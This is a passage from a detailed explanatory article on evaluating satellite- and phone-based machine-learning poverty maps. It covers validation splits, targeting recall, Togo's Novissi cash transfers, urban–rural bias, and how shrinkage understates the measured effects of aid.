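They also compared the map with data not used in training. Across 979 districts and similar areas in 15 countries, it explained 72% of the variation in a wealth index built from censuses. In a government survey of Togo, it explained 76% of the variation between individual cells. In a similar survey of Nigeria, it explained 50% between cells and 71% between local government areas.

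These results are strong, but an independent survey doesn't necessarily test a model somewhere new. Togo and Nigeria both had DHS data in the training set, so those checks provide little evidence about the model's accuracy in the 79 countries that had none. The leave-one-country-out test comes closer, but it is still relatively easy because the wealth index and the inputs are both relative to each country's own average. A model that wrongly put Ethiopia's general level of wealth at Kenya's would score just as well. Meta's *Relative Wealth Index*, the page for the public version of the map, describes its estimates as relative to other places in the same country.

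Other researchers have since checked the map against national data, and the table shows their results. *Strengths and limitations of relative wealth indices derived from big data* (Sartirano, Kalimeri and colleagues, 2023) provides the results for Indonesia. *The adoption of non-pharmaceutical interventions and the role of digital infrastructure* (2022) provides those for three Latin American countries, and the World Bank's *How partial registries and data fusion can improve targeting* provides those for Kenya and Malawi.

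| Places compared | Measure used to check the map | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rural Kenya, villages | Asset index | 0.84 |
| Rural Kenya, villages | Predicted poverty | 0.40 |
| El Salvador, municipalities | Human Development Index | 0.77 |
| Indonesia, regencies | Asset index | 0.75 (rank) |
| Colombia, municipalities | Multidimensional poverty index | −0.59 |
| Ecuador, municipalities | Human Development Index | 0.58 |
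| Malawi, villages in 10 districts | Predicted consumption | 0.14 (rank) |

The negative sign for Colombia is expected because that index measures poverty. The two Kenyan figures come from the same data, so the gap between them is due to the choice of ground truth. Unlike the asset index, the poverty measure accounts for how many people share a household's consumption.

Indonesia was in some ways a hard test, because the map's Indonesian training data came from a 2002 survey and Sartirano and colleagues compared its estimates with a survey from 2020. In regions that the 2002 survey had missed, the rank correlation was still 0.70. A long gap between surveys may matter less for a map of relative wealth, because rich districts tend to stay richer than poor ones. The map was still not safe for choosing who gets aid. In a simulated programme for the poorest 14%, using it instead of the survey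 index would have left out about a third of those eligible.

The worst result by far was in Malawi. *Integrating Survey and Geospatial Data for Geographical Targeting of the Poor* (Gualavisi and Newhouse, 2025) ran that test in ten poor districts, where the differences between villages were probably small. A model trained on better local data, from all the households in 450 villages, ranked villages far more accurately on the same test, with a correlation of 0.61. But its training labels and the benchmark both used consumption estimated from household traits, so they may share errors that raise its score.

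A checker without ground truth can still compare maps by different teams. *A Comparative Analysis of Wealth Index Predictions in Africa* (Karsai, Kertész and Espín-Noboa, 2024) compares three maps, including Chi and colleagues', in six countries, after converting their estimates to a scale from 0 to 100. In Uganda, two of the maps used the same surveys, yet their average wealth estimates were 22 and 42. The maps cover slightly different sets of places, but that seems unlikely to explain such a gap, so at least one of them must be badly wrong about the general level of wealth. Agreement would have been weaker evidence, because all three maps were trained on DHS surveys and could share the surveys' faults.

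### How to choose a split

The choice of split should start from the places where people will use the model:

1. List those places, along with the year and the outcome that the estimates are for.
2. Measure how far each one is from the nearest surveyed place. Note how old that survey is, and whether the climate, the type of housing and the share of people in towns are similar.
3. Choose a split that puts the test places about as far from the training places, in distance and in time. If the model has to work in a new region and a later year, hold out both together.
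4. Keep near-duplicates on the same side of the split. These include parts of one town, overlapping images, and the same place in different months.
5. Choose the model's settings using only the training places, and divide those in the same way. Otherwise the settings may suit a model that copies its neighbours.
6. Report the score for every held-out region or country as well as the average. Marty and Duhaut (2024), in *Global poverty estimation using private and public sector big data sources*, explained 55% of the variation in wealth between survey clusters on average across 59 countries, but the figure for individual countries ranged from 14% to 85%.

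Suppose a government has surveyed 500 villages at random across the south of a country, but fighting has kept interviewers out of the north. Unsurveyed southern villages are typically 8 kilometres from the nearest surveyed one, while northern villages are 150 kilometres away. In a random split, the test villages are about 9 kilometres from the nearest training village and R² is 0.62, which is a reasonable estimate for the rest of the south. To estimate accuracy in the north, the checker holds out each southern province in turn, which raises the typical distance to nearly 140 kilometres. The average R² is then 0.35, but it is only 0.10 in the driest province, where people live by herding, as most northerners do. The government should expect the northern map to be about as inaccurate as the map of that province, but it can be certain only by measuring some northern villages.

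## Measuring errors by the decision the estimate will drive

When an aid programme uses a poverty map to decide which villages get help, an error matters only if it moves a village across the cut-off. R² averages the errors over all villages, rich and poor, so a government that knows its map's R² for every province still doesn't know how many of its poorest villages the map would miss.

The table shows ten villages in order of their true wealth, with estimates from two invented maps. The government can afford to help three of the villages.

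| True wealth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Map B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Map A's squared errors total 20, compared with 82.5 for guessing the average for every village, so its R² is 0.76. Map B gives the seven richest villages the same estimate, and its R² is only 0.32. But the three lowest estimates on Map A belong to the villages with true wealth of 1, 4 and 5, so the government would miss two of the three poorest villages if it used Map A and find all three if it used Map B.

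Three measures describe these mistakes:

exclusion error = eligible places left out ÷ all eligible places

inclusion error = selected places that are not eligible ÷ all selected places

recall = 1 − exclusion error

Recall at a fixed budget is the share of truly eligible places that a programme reaches when it selects as many of the places estimated to be poorest as it can afford. With Map A and a budget for three villages, recall is 1/3, and exclusion and inclusion error are both 2/3. The two errors are always equal when the programme selects exactly as many places as are eligible, because an ineligible place replaces each eligible one left out. With a budget for five villages, a programme using Map A would select all three of the poorest villages and two ineligible ones, so exclusion error would be zero and inclusion error 40%.

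Recall therefore means little without the budget and a comparison with chance. Choosing three villages out of ten at random would find 30% of the poorest on average, so Map A's 33% is barely better than chance. Recall also counts every missed village equally, however poor, so it helps to report the average wealth of the missed villages.

### What a given R² implies for recall

A checker who has only an R² can still make a rough estimate of recall. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, give a formula for the case where both true wealth and the model's errors follow bell curves:

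recall = Φ₂(z_α, z_β; √R²) ÷ β

Here β is the share of people who are eligible and α is the share the programme can reach. The values z_α and z_β are the points on a standard bell curve below which the shares α and β lie. Φ₂ is the probability that two bell-curve variables with a correlation of √R² fall below z_α and z_β respectively. The formula divides the chance that a person is both poor and estimated to be poor by the chance that a person is poor.

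For a programme that aims at the poorest 20% and can afford to help 20%, it gives these results:

| R² | Recall | Exclusion error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 56% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 43% |
| 0.70 | 68% | 32% |
| 0.90 | 82% | 18% |

Yeh and colleagues reached an R² of 0.70 for African villages. At that accuracy, using the estimates to target the poorest fifth of villages would still miss about a third of those villages. The real share could be higher, because the formula assumes errors are equally large at every level of wealth, and satellite models have been weakest at telling poor villages from nearly poor ones.

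At an R² of 0.25, the formula gives a rise in recall from 44% to 69% if a bigger budget lets the programme reach 40% of people instead of 20%. Raising R² by 0.20 instead increases recall to only 54%. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found a similar pattern in data on German jobseekers, though the better choice depends on what each improvement costs. They ignored inclusion errors, which makes sense if a caseworker follows up on each person selected, but less so if the programme just sends them cash.

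### Togo's Novissi programme

In April 2020, Togo's government launched Novissi, an emergency programme that sent about $20 a month by mobile phone to people hurt by the Covid-19 lockdowns. The country had no social registry (a list of households and their living standards), and its latest census, from 2011, had no data on wealth. The government did have a recent voter roll that recorded people's occupations. In the first phase, it used this roll to pay about 510,000 informal workers around the capital, such as hairdressers and taxi drivers.

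It then wanted to reach the rural poor. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how they helped to design this expansion and then tested it. The selection had two steps:

1. Rank Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units, using the satellite wealth map by Chi and colleagues, and keep the 100 poorest.
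2. Estimate the daily consumption of each phone subscriber in those cantons from call detail records, and pay the people with the lowest estimates. There was enough money for 29% of those who registered.

The researchers needed survey data to train and check the phone model, but neither of their two surveys was sufficient. In 2018 and 2019, interviewers visited 6,171 households across the country, spending about three hours with each to measure its consumption, but they reached few homes in the 100 poorest cantons. For the second survey, in September 2020, interviewers phoned 8,915 subscribers whose phone records suggested they lived in those cantons. These 40-minute interviews did not measure consumption.

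The team filled this gap with a proxy means test. They used the earlier survey to find the 12 household traits that together best predicted consumption, then applied the resulting formula to the people they had interviewed by phone. For the rural programme, they used the formula's results as the ground truth to train and test the phone model. But the formula accounted for only about 48% of the variation in consumption nationwide, and a version fitted to rural households alone accounted for 17% of the variation among them.

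The table shows each method's exclusion error when it selects 29% of people with the aim of reaching the poorest 29%. The national figures come from a simulation that used the earlier survey and took measured consumption as the ground truth.

| Method | Rural programme | National simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest occupation (farm workers) first | 59% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 61% | 55% |
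| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts first | 68% | 60% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers first, as in phase one | 78% | 76% |
| Asset index | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | – | 40% |
| Proxy means test | – | 37% |

In the rural programme, the phone model did better than every alternative that was feasible at the time. Out of every 100 people in the poorest 29%, it would have reached 47, compared with 39 for the better of the two geographic methods. J-PAL's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Togo's Emergency Cash Transfer*, a summary by a network of anti-poverty researchers, puts the reduction in wrongly excluded people at 4–21%. These reductions are relative, so a fall in the error rate from 67% to 53% counts as 21%, and a fall from 52% to 50% counts as 4%.

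Choosing informal workers first did worse than a lottery, but the government had adopted that rule to help people who had lost their work, and they were not necessarily the poorest.

The last three methods in the table require data that Togo did not have for its whole population. If Togo had built a social registry, a proxy means test would have left out 37% of the poorest people nationwide, compared with 50% for the phone model. The 37% figure is a best case, because the researchers fitted and tested the test's formula on the same survey (though on different households), and such formulas become less accurate with age. Even so, J-PAL concludes that phone targeting should not replace traditional methods where there is enough data and time to use them.

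### How the proxy affects the 53%

The 53% measures disagreement with the proxy means test, which also makes mistakes. A phone model that reproduced the test perfectly would still have missed 37% of the people who were poorest by consumption in the national survey, and probably more in the countryside, where the test is weaker. The rural programme's true exclusion error was therefore probably above 53%.

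The ranking of the methods is more trustworthy. When Aiken and colleagues replaced consumption with the proxy in the national simulation, every method scored better, but the phone model gained little relative to the others. The rural results may even understate its lead over the prefecture method, because the proxy formula includes a person's prefecture, which favours that method.

The bell-curve formula fits these results closely. The phone model's estimates had a correlation of 0.41 with the proxy in the rural survey and 0.46 with consumption in the national one. For a budget of 29%, the formula predicts recall of 47% and 49%, and the researchers found 47% and 50%. These correlations correspond to an R² of about 0.2, which was enough to improve on the government's other options, though it would look like failure in most studies of poverty maps.

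A later study in southern Bangladesh avoided the proxy problem by measuring the consumption of 5,006 households. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) tested how well three methods could find the poorest 21%. Recall was 52% for a proxy means test, 32% for phone data and 26% for meetings at which residents ranked their neighbours, against 21% for random choice. Phone data was only modestly better than chance, but a proxy means test requires a survey of every household. The researchers estimate that phone targeting would be the best use of money for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes, those with small budgets for the number of households they have to screen.

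### Using an old model or old phone records

The main Togo results are for a favourable case, in which the survey ended just before the payments began. To measure how much a delay would worsen the results, Aiken and colleagues trained a model on the 2018–2019 survey and used it to rank people from the 2020 survey, first using their 2020 phone records and then their 2019 records. They compared both rankings with the 2020 proxy.

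With a model or phone data about 18 months old, the share of selected people who were truly poor fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. That would remove most of the phone model's 8-point lead over the prefecture method. Old phone records would also have provided no estimate for 21% of the numbers in the 2020 survey, because those numbers had not been on the network in 2019.

The old survey's age may not explain the whole loss. That survey covered the whole country in person, while the new one covered poor rural areas by phone, so the test changed the population as well as the year. But a government that reuses a national model for a rural emergency would face both changes and could lose about as much.

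### People without phones

The evaluations in Togo covered only people with phones, since Novissi could not pay anyone else. In the 2018–2019 survey, 65% of adults owned a phone, but in rural areas 71% of men and 33% of women did. Households that gave interviewers no phone number were poorer, consuming an average of $1.75 per person per day, compared with $2.56 for the others.

Applicants faced other obstacles. About 87% of adults were on the voter roll. Roughly 40% of voters in eligible cantons tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded, after four attempts on average. Between 3% and 27% of registrations came from phone numbers with no recent history, which the model could not score. The model's recall was 61% among poor people who registered, higher than in the full survey.

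If these rates also held for the poorest adults, about 25 out of every 100 would have completed registration and the programme would have selected only 11 to 15 of them. This rough calculation suggests that the whole programme's exclusion error was far above the model's 53%, and that a better model alone could not have fixed it.

In *Program targeting with machine learning and mobile phone data*, Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues (2023) tested two ways to treat households without phones, using data from an aid programme in 80 of the poorest villages of Balkh province, Afghanistan. The ground truth was whether a household had been designated "ultra-poor". Villagers and officials had given about 6% of households this designation, based on a community ranking and a check of criteria such as having no adult male earner.

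The researchers could match phone records to only 535 households, of which 27% were ultra-poor because the survey had deliberately oversampled them. In this sample, phone data found 42% of the ultra-poor, measured consumption 45% and an asset index 49%, while a combination of all three found 55%. Random choice would have found 27%. With so few households, the gaps between the three separate methods could easily be due to chance. Even measured consumption, the usual standard for judging other methods, missed over half of the households that communities and officials had identified as the poorest.

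The team then added the households without phones and reweighted the sample to match the villages. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen ultra-poor household ranks as poorer than a randomly chosen household that is not ultra-poor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ranking households without phones as the poorest gave an AUC of 0.68, while ranking them as the least poor gave 0.51.

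However, AUC averages over every possible budget. With a budget for about 5% of households, recall was 11% when households without phones came first and 12% when they came last. About 16% of households had no phone, so putting them first used up the budget on a random selection from that group. Ranking them first would have helped only a larger programme, and would give people a reason to hide their phones if the government did it regularly.

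In Bangladesh, only 4% of the surveyed households had no phone, and they were slightly better off on average than the rest, so putting them first would have made little sense.

### Finding the poorest communities in Sri Lanka

Many programmes choose places instead of individuals. In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) measured recall for Sri Lanka's 13,985 smallest administrative units, which typically cover one or a few villages. They combined phone records with satellite data and used an asset index from the 2012 census as ground truth. In each test they held out a fifth of the country's 331 divisional secretariats, larger units that each contain many of the small ones.

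When the budget covered a quarter of the small units, the best models found 83% of the poorest quarter. Choosing the units with the dimmest night lights found 45%, and random choice would have found 25%. With a random split, the models found 87%.

When a whole province was held out, the model's recall for the poorest quarter of its units ranged from 94% in the wealthy Western Province to 46% in the Northern Province, which the civil war had damaged. Recall also fell when the budget covered fewer units. The model found 65% of the 500 poorest units in the country but 55% of the 100 poorest, so an agency that can afford to help only 100 communities should not rely on the 83% figure.

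The asset index itself is a larger problem. Algama and colleagues compared it with official estimates of consumption poverty for the 331 divisional secretariats. Only 17 of the 25 poorest by consumption were also among the 25 poorest by assets, so a model that reproduced the index perfectly would miss the other 8, or 32%. Both measures use data from the same census, so they may agree more than two independent measures would.

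The study did not compare the model's selections with consumption, but counting puts limits on how well they could match. Suppose a map selects 25 secretariats, and 21 of them are among the 25 poorest by assets. In the worst case, the 4 it misses are all poor by consumption, and it finds only 13 of the 25 poorest by that measure. In the best case, its 4 wrong choices are all poor by consumption, and it finds 21. A map with 84% recall on the asset index could therefore have anywhere from 52% to 84% recall on consumption.

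The 83% may also be too high because of leakage, which happens when information about the test answers reaches the model during training. Part of the model's input came from a neural network trained to summarise satellite images. There is no record of whether the researchers kept the test areas' wealth values out of that network's training. If they did not, holding those areas out later would not remove the leakage. Leakage could also occur if neighbouring areas on either side of a split shared phone towers.

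The paper lists other limits. The data are from 2012 and 2013, and the scores count every unit equally, however many people live there. All 1,925 units labelled as poor for training were rural, so the study provides little evidence about whether such a map could find poor neighbourhoods in cities.

### Errors between and within cities and countryside

Part of phone models' accuracy comes from where people live. In Togo's national survey, features showing only where people made their calls had a correlation of 0.42 with consumption, compared with 0.46 for the full set. A satellite map can likewise get a high score by telling cities from countryside. For example, suppose three villages have wealth of 1, 2 and 3, three city neighbourhoods have wealth of 7, 8 and 9, and a map gives every village a 2 and every neighbourhood an 8. Its squared errors total 4, compared with 58 for guessing the overall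 average everywhere, so its R² is 0.93. Within the villages, its R² is 0, so it can't help an agency find the poorest village.

Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, looked for this effect in ten countries. In each, they trained a model on satellite features from 75% of the surveyed places and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. The rank correlation between estimated and true wealth was 0.71 to 0.83 nationally, 0.51 to 0.74 within urban areas, and 0.40 to 0.82 within rural areas. In every country, the correlation was clearly lower within urban areas, rural areas or both than it was nationally.

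They also trained a model to predict only whether a place was urban, then treated its output as an estimate of wealth.

| Country | Rank correlation with wealth: wealth model | Rank correlation with wealth: urban model |
|---|---|---|
| Honduras | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Indonesia | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Peru | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Mexico | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| India | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| United States | 0.71 | 0.24 |

In Honduras, Indonesia and Peru, a model trained to recognise urban areas, without any wealth data, did almost as well as one trained on wealth. Most of the national score in those countries could therefore come from recognising towns. That can't be true in India or the United States, where urban areas are only slightly richer and the wealth model did much better than the urban model.

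When simulated aid programmes targeted the poorest fifth of places in a whole country, recall ranged from 54% to 71% across countries. It fell as low as 38% when they targeted the poorest fifth of rural places, and as low as 46% for urban places. Many real programmes operate only in cities or only in the countryside, so a national score may make their map look much better than it is.

The maps also divided aid wrongly between cities and the countryside, for two reasons. First, shrinkage made poor rural areas look richer than they were, so the countryside received too little in eight of the ten countries. In Peru, for example, 97% of the selected places should have been rural, but only 92% were. Second, the models associated built-up areas with wealth and so missed poor urban neighbourhoods. This seems to have been the stronger effect in the Philippines and the United States, where the countryside's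 share was 2 to 3 percentage points too high.

To test whether ordinary noise could explain these errors, Aiken and colleagues added random errors of the same average size to the true wealth values and repeated the selection. In the Philippines and the United States, the added noise shifted aid in the opposite direction from the satellite maps, so noise alone was not the cause.

The team tried two simple corrections. The first shifted all urban estimates by one amount and all rural estimates by another, so that each group's average matched the surveys. This often helped, but it sent more aid to rural areas in every country, which could make the error worse in the Philippines and the United States. The second set separate aid quotas for urban and rural areas, based on the survey data, and brought the division of aid close to the correct one in all ten countries.

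Both corrections require reliable records of which places are urban. When the researchers used a satellite model's guesses instead, the division of aid improved little or not at all. Neither correction changes how places rank within rural areas or within cities, so an agency working only in rural areas would choose the same villages as before.

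## Why accurate maps can miss change and the effects of aid

A map that correctly identifies the poorest villages may still be useless for finding out whether an aid programme made them richer. Judging the programme requires measuring changes within the same villages, which over a few years are usually small compared with the large differences between villages used to choose them.

### Predicting change over time

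Yeh and colleagues' satellite model explained about 70% of the variation in wealth between African villages. The models they trained to predict how much each village's wealth had changed explained only 15 to 17% of the variation in those changes.

The study measured changes in wealth in two ways. The DHS visits different villages in each round, so the first method matched each village to the nearest one in an earlier round and subtracted one wealth score from the other. Some of the measured change is therefore just the difference between two villages. The second method used World Bank surveys that return to the same households, about 9,000 of them in five countries. The two methods gave much the same results. Night lights were almost as good as daytime images for estimating levels of wealth, but they explained less than 1% of the changes, probably because they varied little from year to year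 in the places surveyed.

Survey noise makes any such test very hard to pass. Subtracting one survey from another cancels out most of the real wealth but adds together the noise in both. Suppose true wealth has a variance of 1 across villages, true changes have a variance of 0.05, and each survey adds noise with a variance of 0.15. One survey then has a reliability of 1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.87, but the difference between two surveys has a reliability of only 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.30) = 0.14. Even a model that predicted every true change perfectly would therefore score only about 0.14.

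The average change in the African data was 0.08 standard deviations of the wealth index, and a simulation by Yeh and colleagues suggested that it would be hard for any model to outperform theirs. The low score is therefore weak evidence against the model, but a poor model would also score low, so the score doesn't show that the model detects change well.

The researchers also measured change with an index built directly from the changes in what each household owned, instead of subtracting two wealth scores. This index gives more weight to the possessions that changed most. Models explained 35% of the variation in it between villages and about 50% between districts. The rise from 15–17% to 50% comes partly from averaging over districts and partly from switching to an index that is easier to predict.

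### How shrinkage hides the effect of aid

Estimates of change can also be wrong for a reason that has nothing to do with survey noise. Most models are trained to make their squared errors as small as possible. Suppose several villages look identical in satellite images, so that the model has to give them all the same estimate, c. Its average squared error for them is:

average of (true wealth − c)² = variance of their true wealth + (their average wealth − c)²

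Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c is the villages' average wealth, so that average is the best estimate. It is too high for the poorest of these villages and too low for the richest. When the images contain less information about wealth, more villages look alike and the estimates move closer to the overall average, an effect called shrinkage.

For example, suppose two villages look poor and have wealth of 20 and 40, while two others look rich and have wealth of 40 and 60. The best estimates are each pair's average, 30 and 50. True wealth ranges over 40 points, but the estimates range over only 20. R² is 0.5, and the straight line that best predicts the estimates from the true values also has a slope of 0.5. The slope always equals R² when a model gives each group of villages that look alike the group's true average. In real models, the slope can be close to R². In tests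 on DHS data, Pettersson and colleagues' models had an R² of 0.74 to 0.76 and an average slope of 0.79.

They describe shrinkage with a simple equation:

estimate = k × true wealth + m + noise

Here k is the slope, usually between 0 and 1, and m is a constant. To estimate the effect of an aid programme, researchers compare the average for villages that received aid with the average for similar villages that did not. The constant is the same in both averages, so it cancels out, and the noise averages out if it is unrelated to the aid. That leaves:

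estimated effect = k × true effect

Suppose k is 0.6 and m is 16. Villages without aid have an average wealth of 40, and the model's average estimate for them is 0.6 × 40 + 16 = 40. Aid has raised the average in the other villages to 45, but the model's average estimate for them is 0.6 × 45 + 16 = 43. The estimated gain is therefore 3 points when the true gain is 5, and adding more villages would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 5.

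A test of how well a map ranks places cannot detect this problem, because a model's estimates can have a correlation of 1 with the truth and still underestimate the effect of aid by 40%.

### Surveys and phone records in Togo

The Novissi programme, which used phone records to choose poor recipients in rural Togo, also included a randomised experiment. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) used the experiment to test whether phone records could replace a survey in measuring the effects of the payments.

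The experiment covered 49,083 eligible people who registered between November 2020 and January 2021. A lottery assigned 27,673 of them to receive five monthly payments immediately, worth about $15.50 for women and $13 for men. The other 21,410 received the same total from June 2021, without knowing in advance that they would. In May 2021, before the second group was paid, interviewers called 24,294 of these people and obtained 9,511 usable surveys. The interviewers did not know who had been paid.

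The researchers then estimated the same outcomes from phone records for nearly everyone in the experiment. They trained one set of models on a survey from September 2020, before the payments, and another on the May 2021 survey. The table shows the estimated effects in standard deviations, along with the R² of the models trained on the later survey.

| Outcome | Survey | Phone, trained before payments | Phone, trained after payments | R² (trained after) |
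|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food security | 0.064 | −0.003 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Mental health | 0.072 | – | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Perceived economic status | 0.040 | −0.013 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Access to health care | 0.010 | – | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| All seven outcomes combined | 0.061 | – | 0.015 | 0.026 |

The survey provided good evidence that the payments had improved food security and mental health, and weaker evidence that they had improved perceived economic status. The phone estimates showed no clear effect on food security or economic status. They gave borderline evidence of an effect on mental health, but it was less than half the size of the survey's. They also gave borderline evidence of an effect on access to health care, where the survey showed no clear effect. J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys to Evaluate the Impact*, which summarises the published article, gives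 slightly different figures for mental health and access to health care, 0.030 and 0.031, but reaches the same conclusion.

With an R² below 0.01, shrinkage alone would hide nearly all of an effect. Aiken and colleagues doubt that survey noise was the main reason the models predicted these outcomes so badly, because the survey was precise enough to detect the effects. They also trained a model to predict who had received payments, which they knew without error, and it did barely better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.52.

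They consider several other explanations:

- Everyone in the experiment was poor and lived in a poor rural area, so there was little variation to predict. This helps to explain why the models did worse than earlier ones on the proxy means test, but not why they did even worse on food security.
- Phone use may reflect long-term poverty more than short-term hardship, as the four-country comparison of phone models also suggested.
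- Poverty was more concentrated in particular cantons than food insecurity or poor mental health were, so knowing where people lived was less help in predicting the other outcomes.
- The payments were small. They changed common measures of phone use, such as the number of calls, by only 0.01 to 0.06 standard deviations.
- The link between phone use and poverty may have shifted during the pandemic. For the proxy means test, the model trained before the payments had an R² of 0.030 on later data, compared with 0.049 for the one trained afterwards.

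Giving the models changes in phone use as inputs, instead of levels, did not help. Nor did using only two weeks of records.

Larger payments might be easier to detect. Aiken and colleagues cite work by Huang, Hsiang and Gonzalez-Navarro on one-time $1,000 payments in rural Kenya, where estimates from satellite images of housing were similar to survey results, though noisier. It is also much easier to see a new roof in a satellite image than to infer a better diet from phone calls.

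### Changing what the model is trained to do

One remedy is to make shrinkage costly during training. Ratledge, Cadamuro and colleagues (2021), in *Using Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Estimate the Livelihood Impact*, did this to study the expansion of Uganda's electricity grid. They divided the surveyed villages into five equal groups by wealth and added a penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

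loss = average squared error + λ × (largest average error in any of the five groups)²

They also included a standard penalty on large weights. If the average errors from the poorest group to the richest are +6, +2, 0, −2 and −5, the penalty on these errors is 36λ. Shrinkage produces this pattern, so the model can reduce the penalty by spreading its estimates out. The researchers tried several values of λ and chose 5, which brought the slope closest to 1. This version had an R² of 0.63, compared with 0.69 for the most accurate version.

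They then compared villages that the grid reached in 2011 or 2012 with villages still unconnected in 2016. With the new loss, electricity appeared to raise wealth by 0.22 index units, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.37. With the ordinary loss, the estimate was 0.13, and its interval included zero. The theory of shrinkage predicts a difference in this direction, but nobody knows the true effect, so this doesn't prove that 0.22 is correct. The working paper converts the 0.22 estimate to 0.17 standard deviations of wealth. The version published in 2022, *Using machine learning to assess the livelihood impact of electricity access*, reports a gain of up to 0.15.

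People who download a finished map cannot use this remedy, because it requires control over the model's training. The remedy also works only if a slope of 1 across surveyed villages holds for the study villages as they change over time.

### Correcting a finished map

Pettersson and colleagues proposed two corrections that do not change the model. Both reuse ground truth from when the map was made, so aid programmes do not each need a new survey.

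The linear correction has three steps:

1. Take surveyed villages that the model did not train on, and fit a line that predicts the model's estimates from the surveyed values. This gives k and m.
2. Replace each estimate with (estimate − m) ÷ k.
3. Compare the corrected averages for places with and without aid.

In the earlier example, (43 − 16) ÷ 0.6 = 45 and (40 − 16) ÷ 0.6 = 40, which recovers the true gain of 5. The method assumes that a straight line fits, that k is the same in the study as in the surveyed villages, and that the model's errors are unrelated to who received aid. Noise in the survey makes k look smaller than it is. If the survey's reliability is 0.9, a true k of 0.6 will appear as 0.54, and the corrected gain will be 3 ÷ 0.54 = 5.6 instead of 5.

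Dividing by k also enlarges the margin of error by the same factor as the effect. The correction can therefore fix the size of an effect that the map detects, but it can't help detect an effect that the map can't distinguish from noise, as was the case for most effects in Togo.

The other method is based on Tweedie's formula, a result from statistics that uses the distribution of the estimates to work out how far each one is likely to be from the truth. Pettersson and colleagues give it as:

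corrected estimate = (estimate + σ² × s) ÷ k

Here σ² is the variance of the model's errors, and s is the slope of the logarithm of the estimates' distribution at that point. The slope is positive where higher estimates are more common and negative where they are less common. The adjustment can therefore vary along the wealth scale, but the method assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, have the same variance everywhere and are unrelated to aid.

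The formula as printed has a problem with its sign. The tests set k to 1, which leaves only the added term, and for a bell-shaped distribution that term moves estimates towards the average. Suppose the estimates have a mean of 40 and a variance of 100, and σ² is 25. For a village with an estimate of 30, s is 0.1, so the formula gives 32.5. But if the errors are independent of the estimates, villages with a wealth of 27.5 get an average estimate of 30, so the term should be subtracted. The reported improvements suggest that the tests did subtract it, and anyone applying the method should check the sign.

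In a simulation, the researchers generated data with 51 different true effects between −2 and 2, then estimated each effect from a model's predictions. A slope of 1 between the true and estimated effects means the estimates are neither shrunk nor exaggerated.

| Method | Slope | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.535 | 0.48 |
| Changed training loss | 0.641 | 0.37 |
| Prediction-powered inference, with new ground truth for 10% of cases | 0.985 | 0.19 |
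| Linear correction | 1.008 | 0.05 |
| Tweedie correction | 0.995 | 0.04 |

The model's R² was about 0.5, so the uncorrected slope is close to what the theory predicts. But the simulation favoured the corrections because the simulated images depended only on wealth, so aid could affect them only through wealth.

The results on real data were more modest. Across African districts, the Tweedie correction raised the slope from 0.83 to 0.90 and cut the average error from 2.67 to 2.39 points on a wealth scale of 0 to 100. In districts with at least 100 surveyed clusters, the slope reached 0.99. The changed training loss also gave a slope of 0.99 across individual clusters, but it lowered R² to between 0.67 and 0.70.

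Pettersson and colleagues also compared villages in districts that had received World Bank or Chinese aid projects with villages elsewhere, three to eight years later. They calculated each difference in wealth twice, once from survey data and once from the model's estimates. The two results differed by an average of 0.69 points without a correction and 0.57 with the Tweedie correction. The surveyed differences were as large as 27 points, probably much more because of where funders placed their projects than because of what the projects achieved. The test therefore shows that the correction can improve comparisons between places, but it provides little evidence about whether a corrected map can detect a change caused by aid.

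### When the corrections fail

The value of k usually comes from comparing different villages at one time, and it may be much smaller for changes within a village. Suppose k is 0.79 between villages, but families who become richer buy livestock first, which the satellite images do not show. Their wealth rises by 5 points, but the model's estimates rise by only 1. Dividing that 1 point by 0.79 gives 1.3, still far below the true rise of 5.

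The most serious failure occurs when aid changes the link between the signal and wealth. Suppose a programme gives families metal roofs that raise their wealth by 1 point. In the training data only well-off villages had such roofs, so the model's estimates rise by 6 points. Dividing by 0.6 turns this into 10. If d is the part of the rise that aid causes directly, without making anyone richer, then:

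corrected effect = true effect + d ÷ k

In this example d is 5.4, because a true gain of 1 point should have raised the estimates by only 0.6. The correction makes the error larger, and a more accurate k would not help.

To guard against this, Ratledge and colleagues left electricity out of the wealth index and night lights out of the model's inputs. Otherwise, a newly connected village could have looked richer just because its lights were on. Aiken and colleagues similarly excluded mobile money records because Novissi paid people through mobile money. When they added those records to the model that predicted who had been paid, its AUC rose from about 0.52 to 0.998. Mobile money use is also an important predictor of wealth, so a wealth model that included it could have counted the payment itself as an improvement in living standards.

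Such precautions may not be enough. Even without mobile money data, the Togo model trained before the payments estimated that the payments had made people poorer by slightly less than one cent per person per day, a statistically significant result. Shrinkage can make an effect smaller but cannot reverse its sign. Cash is unlikely to have made people poorer, so the payments may have changed phone use in a way that the model associated with poverty.

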